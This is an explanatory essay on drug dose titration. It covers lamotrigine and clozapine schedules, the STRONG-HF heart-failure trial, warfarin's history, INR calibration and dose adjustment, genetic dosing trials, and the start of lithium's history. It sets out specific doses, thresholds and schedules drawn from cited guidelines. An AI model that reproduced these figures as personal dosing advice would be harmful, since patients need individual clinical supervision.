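Smaller steps take longer to reach a working dose. Suppose the most sensitive patient needs a tenth of the dose that the least sensitive one needs, and a doctor starts everyone at the lower dose. The doctor can cover the range in four doublings or in eleven increases of 25%. At one step a week, the least sensitive patient waits four weeks for a working dose with doublings and eleven weeks with 25% increases.

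The spacing depends on how soon the doctor can see the result of a step:

time between steps ≥ time to steady state + delay before harm shows

Steady state takes about five half-lives. The delay varies from hours, for a drop in blood pressure, to weeks, for some immune reactions. If the doctor multiplies the dose by r every T days, and harm shows D days after the dose that caused it, then by that time the patient is taking

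r^(D/T)

times the dose that did the damage. With weekly steps of 25% and a delay of three weeks, that is almost twice the harmful dose. With weekly doublings it is eight times.

If doctors applied the rule strictly, they could take only about one step a month with a drug whose harm takes three weeks to appear. Few patients can wait that long between steps, so doctors need an earlier warning sign or a schedule that past patients have tolerated.

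### Lamotrigine

Lamotrigine, the epilepsy drug that the FDA doesn't class as narrow-margin, still needs a slow schedule. The reason is a rare reaction called Stevens-Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels, and its more extensive form, toxic epidermal necrolysis. Both can kill. *A Case of Toxic Epidermal Necrolysis Caused by Lamotrigine* cites a study of 3,071 patients in which the share who developed a rash rose steeply with the first dose:

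| First dose | Patients with a rash |
|---|---|
| 25 mg | 1% |
| 50 mg | 9% |
| 100 mg | 12% |
| 200 mg | 38% |

These figures cover all rashes, and most lamotrigine rashes are harmless. The evidence on dangerous rashes is mainly a comparison over time. *An International Adult Guideline for Making Clozapine Titration Safer* (de Leon, Schoretsanitis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Stevens-Johnson syndrome became substantially less common after the manufacturer slowed the recommended schedule. *Trigeminal neuralgia*, a practical guide to a severe facial pain, puts the rate of severe rashes since then at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

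Other things may have changed over the same period, including which patients received the drug. In its boxed warning, the FDA says that starting at too high a dose or increasing it too fast may raise the risk of severe rash. But the label's dosing section, reproduced in NDCList's *Lamictal Tablet*, calls this link "yet to be proven" and notes that cases have occurred without these factors.

Valproate, another epilepsy drug, slows the body's removal of lamotrigine, so patients who take both follow a schedule at half the usual speed. They take 25 mg of lamotrigine every other day for two weeks, then 25 mg daily for the next two. The dose then rises by 25 to 50 mg every one or two weeks, reaching 100 mg a day after five to eight weeks. *Lamotrigine-associated SJS/TEN overlap during valproate co-therapy* describes a patient on valproate who instead started at 50 mg a day, four times the recommended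 average starting dose, and developed a severe skin reaction 31 days later.

This slowness has little to do with feedback. Patients who climb slowly end up on the same dose as those who climb fast, with much the same blood level. If the slow climb prevents the rash, the danger lies partly in how quickly the dose rises, which the final level can't reveal. de Leon and colleagues describe the rash as a suspected hypersensitivity reaction, in which the immune system responds to the drug. *Case report*, an account of a rash in an adolescent with bipolar disorder, notes from data on 811 patients that blood levels track lamotrigine's general toxicity, but doctors have no level below which they can rule out a severe rash. The label text in Guideline Central's *lamotrigine (LAMICTAL XR) Drug Information* also warns that a rash may become life-threatening even after the patient stops the drug.

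### Clozapine

Clozapine is the most effective drug for schizophrenia that hasn't responded to other treatment. de Leon and colleagues give its target blood level as 350 to 600 ng/mL, so the top of the range is only 1.7 times the bottom. In the World Health Organization's database of suspected drug reactions, they found 2,077 deaths from pneumonia, 539 from myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle), 308 from seizures and 299 from fainting. Such reports don't prove that the drug was the cause, but raising the dose quickly could plausibly contribute to pneumonia by leaving patients sedated, drooling and prone to inhaling food or saliva.

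A slow increase gives the body time to adapt to the fall in blood pressure that makes patients faint. Seizures become more likely at high blood levels, so small steps help the doctor avoid an overshoot. Myocarditis, like lamotrigine's rash, seems to depend on how fast the dose rises. It begins on average about 21 days into treatment.

The newest guidance comes from Wagner, Korman and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary consensus on prevention, screening and monitoring of clozapine-associated myocarditis*. They surveyed 93 experts, mostly psychiatrists, with cardiologists and pharmacists among the rest, and then 62 experts in a second round. The resulting schedule starts at 12.5 mg a day and reaches about 50 mg on day 7 and 100 to 125 mg on day 14. It is slower than most official ones, some of which *Safety aspects during treatment with clozapine* sets out day by day:

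| Schedule | Daily dose on day 7 |
|---|---|
| European product information | 150 mg |
| Australian guidelines | 100 mg |
| Dutch guideline, hospital patients | 100 mg |
| Dutch guideline, outpatients | 75 mg |
| UK community schedules | 50 mg |
| Wagner and colleagues' panel | 50 mg |

The panel's doses fell short of its 75% threshold for consensus, with 64.5% of the experts preferring the day-7 dose and 67.2% the day-14 dose. Around 90% agreed on an even slower schedule for patients who restart clozapine after myocarditis, with 25 mg on day 7 and 50 mg on day 14.

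Part of the case for slow titration is a comparison between countries. de Leon and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which 2% of Australian patients developed myocarditis, compared with 0.3% elsewhere, and suggest that rapid titration may explain high rates like Australia's. The table gives some reason to doubt this, since Dutch hospital patients reach the same dose as Australians by day 7. Australian doctors also look harder for myocarditis and may overcount it. Wagner and colleagues mention an Australian review in which 13 of 20 recorded cases didn't meet the diagnostic criteria.

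A comparison within Australia is more convincing. *Risk factors for sudden cardiac death or sudden unexplained death* cites a case-control study that found a 26% higher risk of myocarditis for each additional 250 mg of clozapine taken in the first nine days. At that rate, a sevenfold difference in risk would require about 2,000 mg extra, but the whole Dutch hospital schedule totals only 850 mg over those nine days. Raising the dose faster probably increases the risk, but it can't explain most of the gap between Australia and other countries.

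None of these schedules waits three weeks between steps, so doctors look for an earlier sign. Wagner and colleagues recommend weekly blood tests for troponin and C-reactive protein (CRP) during the first four weeks. Troponin leaks from damaged heart muscle, and CRP rises with inflammation anywhere in the body. CRP often rises several days before troponin, but an ordinary infection raises it too. If CRP is abnormal, de Leon and colleagues advise doctors to stop raising the dose and look for an infection. If the tests don't return to normal, the doctor should cut the dose or stop the drug.

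A delay here can make things worse, because inflammation slows the removal of clozapine, so the blood level rises even if the dose stays the same. De Leon and colleagues think a fast titration can set off this cycle by itself. In one group of patients, the worst episodes of inflammation or infection tripled the blood level.

*Successful Clozapine Rechallenge in a 40‐Year‐Old Male Patient With Paranoid Schizophrenia* describes a man who developed myocarditis after his doctors raised his clozapine dose quickly. They did not measure his CRP or troponin before treatment, and they skipped the weekly tests. Even when he had symptoms on days 4, 11 and 12, they did not measure his CRP. He later restarted clozapine successfully.

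Patients also need different final doses. de Leon and colleagues propose six schedules based on ancestry and on factors that slow the drug's removal from the body, such as obesity or valproate. The lowest dose likely to work ranges from 75–150 mg a day in the slowest group to 300–600 mg in the fastest. Ancestry predicts metabolism only roughly, and Wagner and colleagues caution that people may have mixed ancestry or misidentify their own. Doctors can use a blood level to correct the target dose. Patients reach that dose in the fourth week and stay on it for at least five days, and the doctor then measures the trough level and calculates the dose they need.

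### The cost of caution

*10 Principles of Geriatric Psychiatry* extends the maxim to "start low, go slow, but do not stop". Doctors who fear side effects are tempted to leave older patients on doses too low to work, and the patients may end up on several drugs as a result. The hypertension review calls this problem therapeutic inertia, in which a patient stays on the first drug at the first dose although it clearly isn't controlling their blood pressure.

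Underdosing patients with heart failure may lead to more deaths. *Telemonitored standardized titration for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction* cites studies that link slow, incomplete dose increases with more hospital readmissions and a poorer outlook. Sicker patients tolerate lower doses, so some of this link would exist even if the dose made no difference. *Guideline-directed medical therapy for HFrEF* cites a model, based on large trials, in which introducing the drugs faster prevented up to 47 hospital admissions or cardiovascular deaths per 1,000 patients.

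Some patients can't wait at all. The guide to trigeminal neuralgia rules out lamotrigine for a severe attack because the safe schedule is too slow to relieve the pain. For a seizure that won't stop, doctors give a loading dose, a larger first dose that reaches the target range sooner:

loading dose = target level × volume of distribution / F

A loading dose is the volume of distribution multiplied by the target level, so a phenytoin patient with a volume of 50 litres needs 750 mg intravenously to reach 15 mg/L. Without a loading dose, the patient described earlier took 19 days on 400 mg a day to get close to a final level of 18 mg/L. The loading-dose formula doesn't include clearance, so the doctor can use it before knowing how fast the patient removes the drug. But the patient receives the full dose before anyone can measure its effect, and any error in the estimated volume causes a proportional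 error in the level.

### Fast steps with close checking: STRONG-HF

Doctors usually raise the doses of heart-failure drugs slowly, if at all, after a patient leaves hospital. The STRONG-HF trial tested a much faster approach. *Safety, tolerability and efficacy of up-titration of guideline-directed medical therapies* (Mebazaa, Davison and colleagues, 2022) reports its results in 1,078 patients at 87 hospitals in 14 countries. All had been admitted with acute heart failure and were on less than full doses of the recommended drugs. The researchers randomly assigned them to usual care or high-intensity care shortly before discharge.

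High-intensity care covered three types of drug: beta-blockers, which slow the heart; renin-angiotensin blockers, which relax the blood vessels; and mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists, which help the body shed salt and water. Doctors raised each drug to at least half the full dose before patients left hospital, and to the full dose two weeks later if that was safe. At check-ups 1, 2, 3 and 6 weeks after patients joined the trial, the doctor examined them and tested their kidney function, sodium, potassium, glucose, haemoglobin and NT-proBNP, a substance the heart releases under strain.

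The results decided whether the next step could go ahead:

| Finding | What the doctor did |
|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure below 95 mm Hg | Raised none of the three drugs |
| Heart rate below 55 beats a minute | Did not raise the beta-blocker |
| Potassium above 5.0 mmol/L, or kidney filtration below 30 mL/min per 1.73 m² | Did not raise the other two drugs |
| NT-proBNP more than 10% above its level before discharge | Considered holding the beta-blocker and giving more diuretic |

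If a dose step was delayed, the patient came back for an extra safety visit a week after it took place. Patients in usual care followed local practice until the researchers saw them at day 90.

By then, 55% of the high-intensity group were on a full dose of a renin-angiotensin blocker, compared with 2% in usual care. For beta-blockers the figures were 49% and 4%, and for mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists 84% and 46%. Within 180 days, 15.2% of the high-intensity group had died or been readmitted for heart failure, compared with 23.3% in usual care. The difference of 8.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 13.2) means one patient avoided death or readmission for about every twelve treated. Deaths alone were also lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

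The faster increases had side effects. By day 90, 41% of the high-intensity group had reported an adverse event, compared with 29% in usual care. Low blood pressure affected 5%, compared with under 1% in usual care, and high potassium affected 3%, compared with none. Some of the excess may reflect the extra visits, which gave doctors more chances to notice problems. Serious adverse events were about equally common, at 16% and 17%.

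The trial's safety board stopped it early because the benefit was larger than expected, and trials stopped for this reason tend to overestimate the effect. Patients and doctors also knew who was in which group, which could have influenced decisions about readmission. Still, readmissions or deaths from any cause fell by a similar amount. Roche Diagnostics, which sells NT-proBNP tests, paid for the trial but had no part in its design or analysis.

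The high-intensity group had both faster dose increases and more visits (an average of 4.8 in the first 90 days, against 1.0 in the comparison group), so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Mebazaa and colleagues credit the drugs, because four earlier randomised trials of closer follow-up without rapid dose increases found no effect on readmission or death. That argument is reasonable, but it compares different trials with different patients. The fast increases also might not have been safe without the visits, because doctors used the visits to find patients who shouldn't have the next increase.

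In *Optimization of Evidence-Based Heart Failure Medications After an Acute Heart Failure Admission*, Cotter, Deniau and colleagues (2023) found that each extra 10 percentage points of the full dose went with an 11% lower risk of death or readmission within the high-intensity group. But these patients were not randomly assigned to their doses, and doctors gave lower doses to sicker patients. Adverse events were also rarest at the highest doses, affecting 23% of patients compared with 54% at the lowest. A higher dose is unlikely to cause fewer side effects, so the patients who reached high doses were probably healthier to begin with.

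STRONG-HF compared fast, closely checked steps with hardly any steps, because few patients in usual care got close to full doses. A slow schedule that doctors carried through might have done better than usual care. The drugs also suited a fast approach, because their main harms show up in a blood-pressure reading or a potassium test, usually early enough for the doctor to hold or lower the dose.

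*TELEMETRIC-HF*, a trial at a Belgrade hospital, raised doses rapidly in both groups and added remote monitoring in one, so it can test the effect of extra monitoring. To test the effect of speed, researchers would need to monitor both groups equally often and raise doses faster in one.

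## Warfarin: adjusting the dose by a measured effect

Warfarin's main harm is bleeding, and a blood test can show a raised risk before any bleeding starts, much as blood pressure and potassium readings gave early warning in STRONG-HF. But the test result takes several days to reflect a change in dose, and it took decades to make results from different hospitals comparable.

### From spoiled clover to a medicine

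van Gorp and Schurgers (2015), in *New Insights into the Pros and Cons of the Clinical Use*, of these drugs, trace warfarin to the 1920s, when cattle began bleeding to death after eating sweet clover hay. Only mouldy hay did this. Karl Link's group in Wisconsin found that the sick animals had little active prothrombin, a protein that blood needs to clot. After years of work the group isolated the culprit, dicoumarol, which microbes make from a substance in the clover.

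Doctors soon gave dicoumarol to patients, but it was too weak to be a practical rat poison. Link's group made about 150 related compounds in search of a stronger one and named number 42 warfarin, partly after the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation. Warfarin transformed rat control, but doctors were reluctant to give it to people.

In 1951 an army conscript took warfarin in a suicide attempt. The drug acted so slowly that he had time to change his mind and go to hospital. Doctors there gave him vitamin K, and he recovered completely. Doctors now knew that a person could survive a large overdose and that an antidote existed. Clinical trials followed within a few years.

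### Why the effect lags

The liver needs vitamin K to finish making clotting factors II (prothrombin), VII, IX and X. An enzyme restores each vitamin K molecule after use, so the liver can use the same molecule about 500 times. Warfarin blocks this enzyme. The liver then runs short of usable vitamin K and releases clotting factors that don't work.

Warfarin does not affect the working clotting factors already in the blood, which have to run down first. *Pharmacology of anticoagulants used in the treatment of venous thromboembolism* (Nutescu, Burnett and colleagues, 2016) gives the half-life of each factor. The table uses values from within their ranges to show how much of each would remain if production stopped completely. A normal dose only slows production, so the real fall is smaller.

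| Protein | Half-life | After 1 day | After 3 days | After 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor VII | 5 hours | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Factor IX | 24 hours | 50% | 13% | 3% |
| Factor X | 36 hours | 63% | 25% | 10% |
| Factor II (prothrombin) | 60 hours | 76% | 44% | 25% |
| Protein C | 8 hours | 13% | 0% | 0% |

The loss of factor VII alone slows the clotting test, so a patient's result can start to look good while three-quarters of the prothrombin remains. Warfarin also depletes protein C early, and because protein C restrains clotting, a patient may clot more easily than before for the first few days. Doctors treating an existing clot therefore add a fast-acting anticoagulant such as heparin until warfarin takes full effect.

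Warfarin takes three to seven days or more to reach its full effect after the first dose or any change of dose, according to Nutescu and colleagues. The drug also needs time to build up because its half-life is about 40 hours. A doctor who raises the dose every day until the test looks right will probably end up with too high a dose.

### Vitamin K as the antidote

Vitamin K reverses warfarin because the liver can use the added vitamin through another enzyme, which warfarin doesn't block. The liver then has to make new clotting factors, which takes at least 6 hours, and more likely 12 to 24, according to *Guidance for the practical management of warfarin therapy* (Witt, Clark and colleagues, 2016). A patient with major bleeding can't wait that long, so doctors also give a concentrate of ready-made clotting factors.

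Vitamin K, the antidote to warfarin, can wear off before the warfarin does. *Warfarin overdose successfully treated using prophylactic vitamin K infusion without severe coagulopathy* (Omoto, Umemura and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman whose clotting test was normal when she reached hospital after an overdose. Her doctors gave her a vitamin K infusion anyway. Her test result stayed close to normal until they stopped the infusion about three days later, then began to rise. She recovered without bleeding. The paper also cites an earlier patient who got a small dose of vitamin K and returned the next day with a nosebleed and a far worse test result than at his first visit.

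The hospital also measured the level of warfarin in the woman's blood, but an outside laboratory took a month to return the results.

### The prothrombin time and the INR

The clotting test is called the prothrombin time. A technician adds calcium and a reagent called thromboplastin to a sample of plasma and measures how many seconds the plasma takes to clot. Thromboplastin contains tissue factor, the protein that starts clotting when a vessel is injured, and fatty molecules on which the reaction takes place. Manufacturers made thromboplastin from different tissues and by different methods, so the same plasma could give very different times with different reagents.

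Laboratories first tried to correct for this by dividing the patient's clotting time by that of normal plasma. The ratio corrected for differences in how fast the reagents clotted normal blood, but not for differences in how strongly they responded to the loss of clotting factors. In the early 1960s doctors realised that a heavily anticoagulated patient could have an unremarkable ratio if the reagent was insensitive. They had been raising the dose to reach the target ratio, and patients bled. Van Gorp and Schurgers report that comparisons between North America and the United Kingdom linked more sensitive tests with fewer haemorrhages.

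The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a common scale in 1983, the international normalized ratio:

INR = (patient's time / normal time)^ISI

The exponent, the international sensitivity index (ISI), is near 1 for a sensitive reagent and higher for a less sensitive one. Suppose normal plasma clots in 12 seconds and a patient's in 24, a ratio of 2.0. If the reagent's ISI is 1, the INR is 2, at the bottom of the usual target range of 2 to 3. If its ISI is 2, the INR is 4 and the patient is in danger of bleeding. A doctor who used the second reagent and aimed for a ratio of 2.5 would in effect be aiming for an INR of 6.25.

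The formula can correct for an insensitive reagent's bias but not its imprecision, because the exponent also magnifies errors in the ratio. If a laboratory's ratio is 5% too high, the INR is 5% too high with an ISI of 1 and about 10% too high with an ISI of 2.

To find a reagent's ISI, laboratories test plasma from about 20 healthy people and 60 patients on stable treatment, using both the new reagent and a reference whose ISI they know. Kumano, Akatsuchi and Amiral (2021), in *Updates on Anticoagulation and Laboratory Tools for Therapy Monitoring*, describe the next step. The laboratory plots the logarithms of the two sets of times against each other, with the reference on the vertical axis, and fits a straight line. Then

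ISI of new reagent = slope × ISI of reference

This follows from requiring both reagents to give a patient the same INR. If one patient's ratio is 2 with the new reagent and 4 with the reference, the new reagent's exponent must be twice the reference's.

The chain of comparisons has to start from a physical stock of reference thromboplastin, which eventually runs out. In 2026 WHO accepted a replacement standard that van der Helm, van Rijn and colleagues (2026) had tested in *International collaborative study for the calibration of a proposed World Health Organization*. Eight trained operators in four European laboratories timed the clots by tilting the tubes by hand, because the ISI would have varied between automated instruments. Their ISI values ranged from 1.04 to 1.12, with an average of 1.08. For a patient with a ratio of 2.5, that range would give an INR from 2.6 to 2.8. The new standard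 replaces two older ones, one human and one from rabbits. Laboratories used to calibrate each replacement against both, and the uncertainty grew each time.

Horsti, Uppa and Vilpo (2008) argued in *A New Generation Prothrombin Time Method for INR* that attempts to harmonise INR results had "failed badly". They blamed the defective clotting factors that warfarin leaves in the blood, which interfere with the test by different amounts depending on the calibration kit. Correcting for this lowered the average INR of 200 patients from 2.68 to 2.30. They had applied for a patent on the correction, and the corrected INR may not predict bleeding or clots any better. Still, a difference of about 0.4 is large when the target range is only 1.0 wide. WHO's rules also allow reagents whose INRs are off by up to 10%.

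### Adjusting the dose

Witt and colleagues recommend starting most patients on 5 or 10 mg a day, and considering less for people over 75, malnourished patients and those with liver disease or heart failure. They reproduce a chart for a patient who takes 5 mg on each of the first two days. From the third day, the doctor measures the INR and reads off that day's dose, in mg:

| INR | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
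|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 1.5 to 1.9 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 2.0 to 3.0 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Above 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The chart sets the dose for an INR of 2.2 at 2.5 mg on day 3 but 7.5 mg on day 6. A patient who reaches that level in two days is probably very sensitive to warfarin, and the INR is still rising. The dose therefore depends on how fast the INR has risen as well as on its value.

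Once the INR has settled, the doctor follows a slower routine:

1. Look for a reason if the INR is out of range. The patient may have missed tablets, changed diet, fallen ill or started another medicine. Witt and colleagues report that nearly half of out-of-range results have no identifiable cause.
2. If earlier results were stable and this one is no more than 0.3 outside the range, keep the dose the same and test again in 7 to 14 days.
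3. If the INR stays out of range, raise or lower the total weekly dose by 5% to 20%.
4. Test again within the next two weeks, while the new dose is taking effect.
5. If the INR is between 4.5 and 10 and the patient isn't bleeding, stop warfarin until it falls. A small oral dose of vitamin K is optional, since it hasn't been shown to prevent major bleeding at these levels. Above 10, give 2.5 mg of vitamin K by mouth.

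If a patient who has been stable on 5 mg a day (35 mg a week) has an INR of 1.8, the doctor leaves the dose alone. If the INR is 1.7 ten days later, the doctor might add half a 5 mg tablet on two days of the week, raising the weekly dose by 14%, to 40 mg.

The second step keeps doctors from changing the dose in response to random variation. Suppose a patient's INR averages 2.5 but varies at random from test to test, with a standard deviation of 0.3. About one result in ten will fall outside 2 to 3. If the doctor changes the dose each time, the changes will push a well-dosed patient out of range. With the extra 0.3 on either side, fewer than one result in a hundred triggers a change. A real drift to 3.2 then goes uncorrected for another week or two, but the risk is usually small. For the same reason, Witt and colleagues advise against skipping a dose or giving an extra one after a slightly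 abnormal result with no clear cause.

Clinics differ in the details. A Chinese programme described in *Web-Based Warfarin Management (Alfalfa App) Versus Traditional Warfarin Management* tolerates a deviation of 0.2. It starts with weekly tests and lengthens the interval by a week after every two results in range, up to a month. After any change of dose, the patient returns to weekly tests. *Measurement of non-VKA oral anticoagulants versus classic ones* cites more recent recommendations that allow up to 12 weeks between tests for stable patients who take their tablets reliably.

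### Time in therapeutic range

A patient who has an INR test once a month spends most of the month unmeasured. Frits Rosendaal and colleagues proposed a way to fill the gaps in 1993, and researchers still use it. It assumes that the INR moves in a straight line from one test to the next. The time in therapeutic range is the share of days on which that line lies inside the target range. If the INR crosses a limit between two tests,

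days until crossing = days between tests × (limit − first INR) / (second INR − first INR)

Suppose a patient with a target INR of 2.0 to 3.0 has results of 1.6 on day 0, 2.4 on day 8 and 3.4 on day 28. A straight line between the first two results crosses 2.0 on day 4, so the four days from then to day 8 count as in range. The line between the second and third results crosses 3.0 on day 20, which adds twelve days. The total is 16 days out of 28, or 57%, although only one of the three tests was in range.

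The straight line between test results is a guess. If a patient's INR is 1.5 at one test and 3.5 at the next, half the days in between count as in range even though neither result was, and a brief spike between two in-range results is missed. The measure also counts an INR of 3.1 the same as one of 8, though the second is much more dangerous. Two patients who each spend 60% of their time in range can therefore face quite different risks.

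### Trials of the starting dose

A bigger first dose might bring patients into range sooner. *Optimal loading dose for the initiation of warfarin* (Heneghan, Tyndel and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 11 randomised trials with 1,340 patients. In two trials that relied on a single INR, starting with 10 mg put more patients in range on day five than starting with 5 mg. Two trials that required two consecutive results didn't confirm the advantage. This could be because some patients on 10 mg were only passing through the range as their INR rose. Witt and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis of patients with clots in the veins, which also didn't settle which dose was better.

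Genetic tests offered another way to choose the dose. One gene, CYP2C9, affects how fast the body removes the more potent form of warfarin, and another, VKORC1, affects the enzyme that warfarin blocks. Nutescu and colleagues report that together they explain between 10% and 45% of the variation in the dose that patients need. Three large randomised trials tested whether knowing a patient's variants helps:

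| | EU-PACT (2013) | COAG (2013) | GIFT (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 455 | 1,015 | 1,650 |
| White patients | 98% | 67% | 91% |
| Days of genetic dosing | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Comparison group's dose | Fixed | From age, size and other clinical facts | From clinical facts |
| Main outcome | Time in range over 12 weeks | Time in range over 4 weeks | INR of 4 or more, major bleeding, clots or death |
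| Result with genetic dosing | 67.4% | 45.2% | 10.8% |
| Result without it | 60.3% | 45.4% | 14.7% |

Genetic dosing helped in EU-PACT and GIFT but made no difference in COAG. Most of the patient characteristics come from *Warfarin dosing strategies evolution and its progress*, a review of the three trials. The EU-PACT results come from *Pharmacogenetics in the Treatment of Cardiovascular Diseases and Its Current Progress*.

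The comparison groups probably explain much of the disagreement. *A randomized trial of genotype-guided dosing of warfarin* reports that the comparison group in EU-PACT took a standard three-day loading regimen. The genetic formula also used facts such as age and weight, which may account for some of its advantage. COAG, reported by Kimmel, French and colleagues (2013) in *A Pharmacogenetic versus a Clinical Algorithm for Warfarin Dosing*, was designed to avoid this problem by using formulas for both groups that differed only in whether they included genetic data. The EU-PACT researchers made the same kind of comparison for two related drugs in *A Randomized Trial of Genotype-Guided Dosing of Acenocoumarol and Phenprocoumon* (2013). Genetic dosing led to slightly more time in range over the first four weeks (52.8% against 47.5%), but the difference was gone by twelve weeks.

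Results also differed by ancestry. Among Black patients in COAG, genetic dosing reduced time in range from 43.5% to 35.2%. For everyone else it rose from 46.1% to 48.8%, which could be chance. The formula included CYP2C9 variants that are common in Europeans but left out several that occur mainly in African Americans. A patient with one of the omitted variants would have been dosed as if the gene were normal and received too much warfarin. Black patients in the genetic group did have more INRs above the range. *Ethnic Diversity and Warfarin Pharmacogenomics* lists this among the reasons the trials disagreed, along with the comparison groups and the difference between loading and maintenance doses.

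GIFT's result is harder to dismiss, because its comparison group also had a clinical formula. Gage, Bass and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of genotype-guided warfarin dosing on clinical events and anticoagulation control*, enrolled people aged 65 or over who were having a hip or knee replaced. They used the genetic formula for longer than COAG did and tested an additional gene. But most of the benefit was in a laboratory result, an INR of 4 or more, which occurred in 56 patients with genetic dosing and 77 without. There were 2 cases of major bleeding with genetic dosing and 8 without, and 33 clots compared with 38, but neither difference was statistically significant.

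Even a good genetic formula adds less once INR results are available because, as with tacrolimus, a few measurements provide much of the information the gene test would have. In COAG, the formula for the first three days explained 48% of the variation in patients' eventual doses. A revised formula for days 4 and 5, which could also use the first INR results, explained 69%. According to the review *Warfarin*, the formulas work least well for patients who need unusually high or low doses, although these are the patients the test could still help most.

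### Bleeding and faulty meters

Gage and colleagues wrote in 2017 that warfarin sent more older Americans to emergency departments than any other drug. This is partly because so many people took it. Estimates of the risk to each patient depend on what researchers count. Nutescu and colleagues report that between 1% and 10% of patients have a major bleed each year. Kumano and colleagues estimate that warfarin raises the rate by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points compared with similar patients not taking it. The range from Nutescu and colleagues includes bleeds that would have happened without warfarin, and covers patients whose INR was poorly controlled.

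Portable meters that use a drop of blood from the finger let patients test themselves at home. Witt and colleagues found that, among home-testing patients with deep-vein clots, those who tested weekly spent 72.9% of the time in range, compared with 65.8% for those who tested less often. People who test every week may also be more careful about taking their tablets, which could explain some of the difference.

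An inaccurate meter can do more harm than no meter, because the doctor acts on the result. ROCKET AF, a trial published in 2011, compared warfarin with a newer anticoagulant, rivaroxaban, in more than 14,000 people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. The researchers measured INRs with a portable meter, the INRatio. In 2014 its manufacturer warned that the meter could read much too low in patients with anaemia and certain other conditions. If a patient's true INR was 2.8 and the meter showed 1.8, the doctor would have raised a dose that was already right. The extra bleeding would have counted against warfarin and made rivaroxaban look safer than it was.

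American and European regulators reanalysed the trial in 2016 and concluded that the faulty readings had little effect on its overall result. But they had laboratory INRs for only some visits, so nobody can say exactly how many bleeds the meters caused.

### Anticoagulants without routine monitoring

Rivaroxaban is a direct oral anticoagulant, like apixaban, edoxaban and dabigatran. Each of these drugs blocks a single clotting factor that is already in the blood, so it works within hours and wears off in a day or so. Their effect at a given dose is much more predictable than warfarin's, and the gap between helpful and harmful doses is wider. Most patients take a fixed dose and never need a clotting test to adjust it.

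*Clinical versus fixed warfarin dosing and the impact on quality of anticoagulation* notes that these drugs have become the first choice for most patients. In the main trials, they prevented clots about as well as warfarin. Van Gorp and Schurgers cite a meta-analysis in which these drugs caused less major bleeding than warfarin. Witt and colleagues single out apixaban, which reduced major bleeding in patients being treated for a new clot.

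Going without measurement is riskier for some patients. The kidneys remove about 80% of dabigatran, and Nutescu and colleagues report that total exposure to the drug is about three times normal in people with moderate kidney disease and six times normal in severe disease. Laboratories can measure levels of these drugs, and Kumano and colleagues list cases in which testing may be worthwhile, such as kidney failure, very high or low body weight, or emergency surgery. But researchers haven't established the levels at which bleeding or clotting becomes more likely, so doctors have no proper target range to compare the results with.

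INR testing can also reveal problems that would go unnoticed with a fixed dose. In 2016 Witt and colleagues preferred warfarin for patients who often miss tablets, because the test would show the missed doses. They also preferred it for patients taking medicines that interact with the newer anticoagulants, because the doctor could correct the warfarin dose.

Two trials have since favoured staying with warfarin-type drugs. INVICTUS, published in 2022, enrolled about 4,500 people with atrial fibrillation and heart valves damaged by rheumatic fever. In the rivaroxaban group, 552 patients died, compared with 442 in the similarly sized group on warfarin or a similar drug, although researchers had expected rivaroxaban to do at least as well. Major bleeding was no more common with the warfarin-type drugs. Fewer strokes in the warfarin group explain only a small part of the difference in deaths.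 Patients in that group also had more contact with their clinics because they needed regular INR tests, which may have helped, but the trial wasn't designed to separate the effect of the visits from that of the drug.

FRAIL-AF, a Dutch trial published in 2023, studied about 1,300 frail people aged 75 or over who were already taking a warfarin-type drug for atrial fibrillation. Half switched to a newer anticoagulant. Within a year, 15.3% of those who switched had a major or otherwise clinically relevant bleed, compared with 9.4% of those who didn't. The researchers stopped the trial early because switching had almost no chance of proving safer. The result is a good reason to keep such patients on a warfarin-type drug they already tolerate. It doesn't show which drug a frail patient should start with, because people who had bled badly on a warfarin-type drug would mostly have stopped taking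 it before the trial began.

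## Lithium: how blood levels made a toxic salt usable

Doctors can dose warfarin by its effect because the INR responds within days, but lithium has no comparable test of its effect. Its main benefit is preventing episodes of mania and depression, which takes months or years to observe, too slowly to guide dosing. Doctors therefore dose it by its level in the blood. The first psychiatric patients took lithium before anyone measured that level, and some of them died.

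### Cade's discovery

The Australian psychiatrist John Cade was testing a false theory when he discovered that lithium calms mania. He suspected that manic patients produced too much of some normal substance, as people with an overactive thyroid produce too much hormone. *The Rise of a Legend* (Fountoulakis, 2025) describes how Cade looked for this substance by injecting patients' urine into guinea pigs. Manic patients' urine seemed to kill the animals at smaller doses than other people's. Urea, a normal component of urine, killed them in the same way, but manic patients had no more of it than anyone else. Cade therefore tested whether uric acid made urea more poisonous. Uric acid hardly dissolves in water, so he used a soluble salt, lithium urate.

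The lithium urate protected the animals instead. *A History of the Pharmacological Treatment of Bipolar Disorder* (López-Muñoz, Shen and colleagues, 2018) reports that all of them survived the urea. Lithium carbonate alone made guinea pigs lethargic for a couple of hours, and Cade decided to try lithium on manic patients. Fountoulakis thinks the lethargy was an early sign of lithium poisoning. Belmaker points out that lithium injected into the abdomen causes painful ulcers, which would also keep an animal still. If either is right, the lethargy was not evidence that lithium calms mania.

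Cade took lithium himself for two weeks and then gave it to ten manic patients. In September 1949 he reported that all ten had improved and five had gone home. He had no comparison group, but chance is unlikely to explain these results, because some of the patients had been ill for years and symptoms came back when patients stopped the drug.

### The death of W.B.

The first of the ten, known as W.B., was a man of about fifty who had been manic for five years. Schioldann reconstructs the case in *Cade's first lithium patient, W.B* from Cade's record cards and other documents. Cade started him on lithium citrate on 29 March 1948 and within days raised each dose fourfold. W.B. began to vomit and wet the bed, but his mania was lifting, so Cade switched him to a low dose of lithium carbonate. W.B. left hospital in July and went back to his old job.

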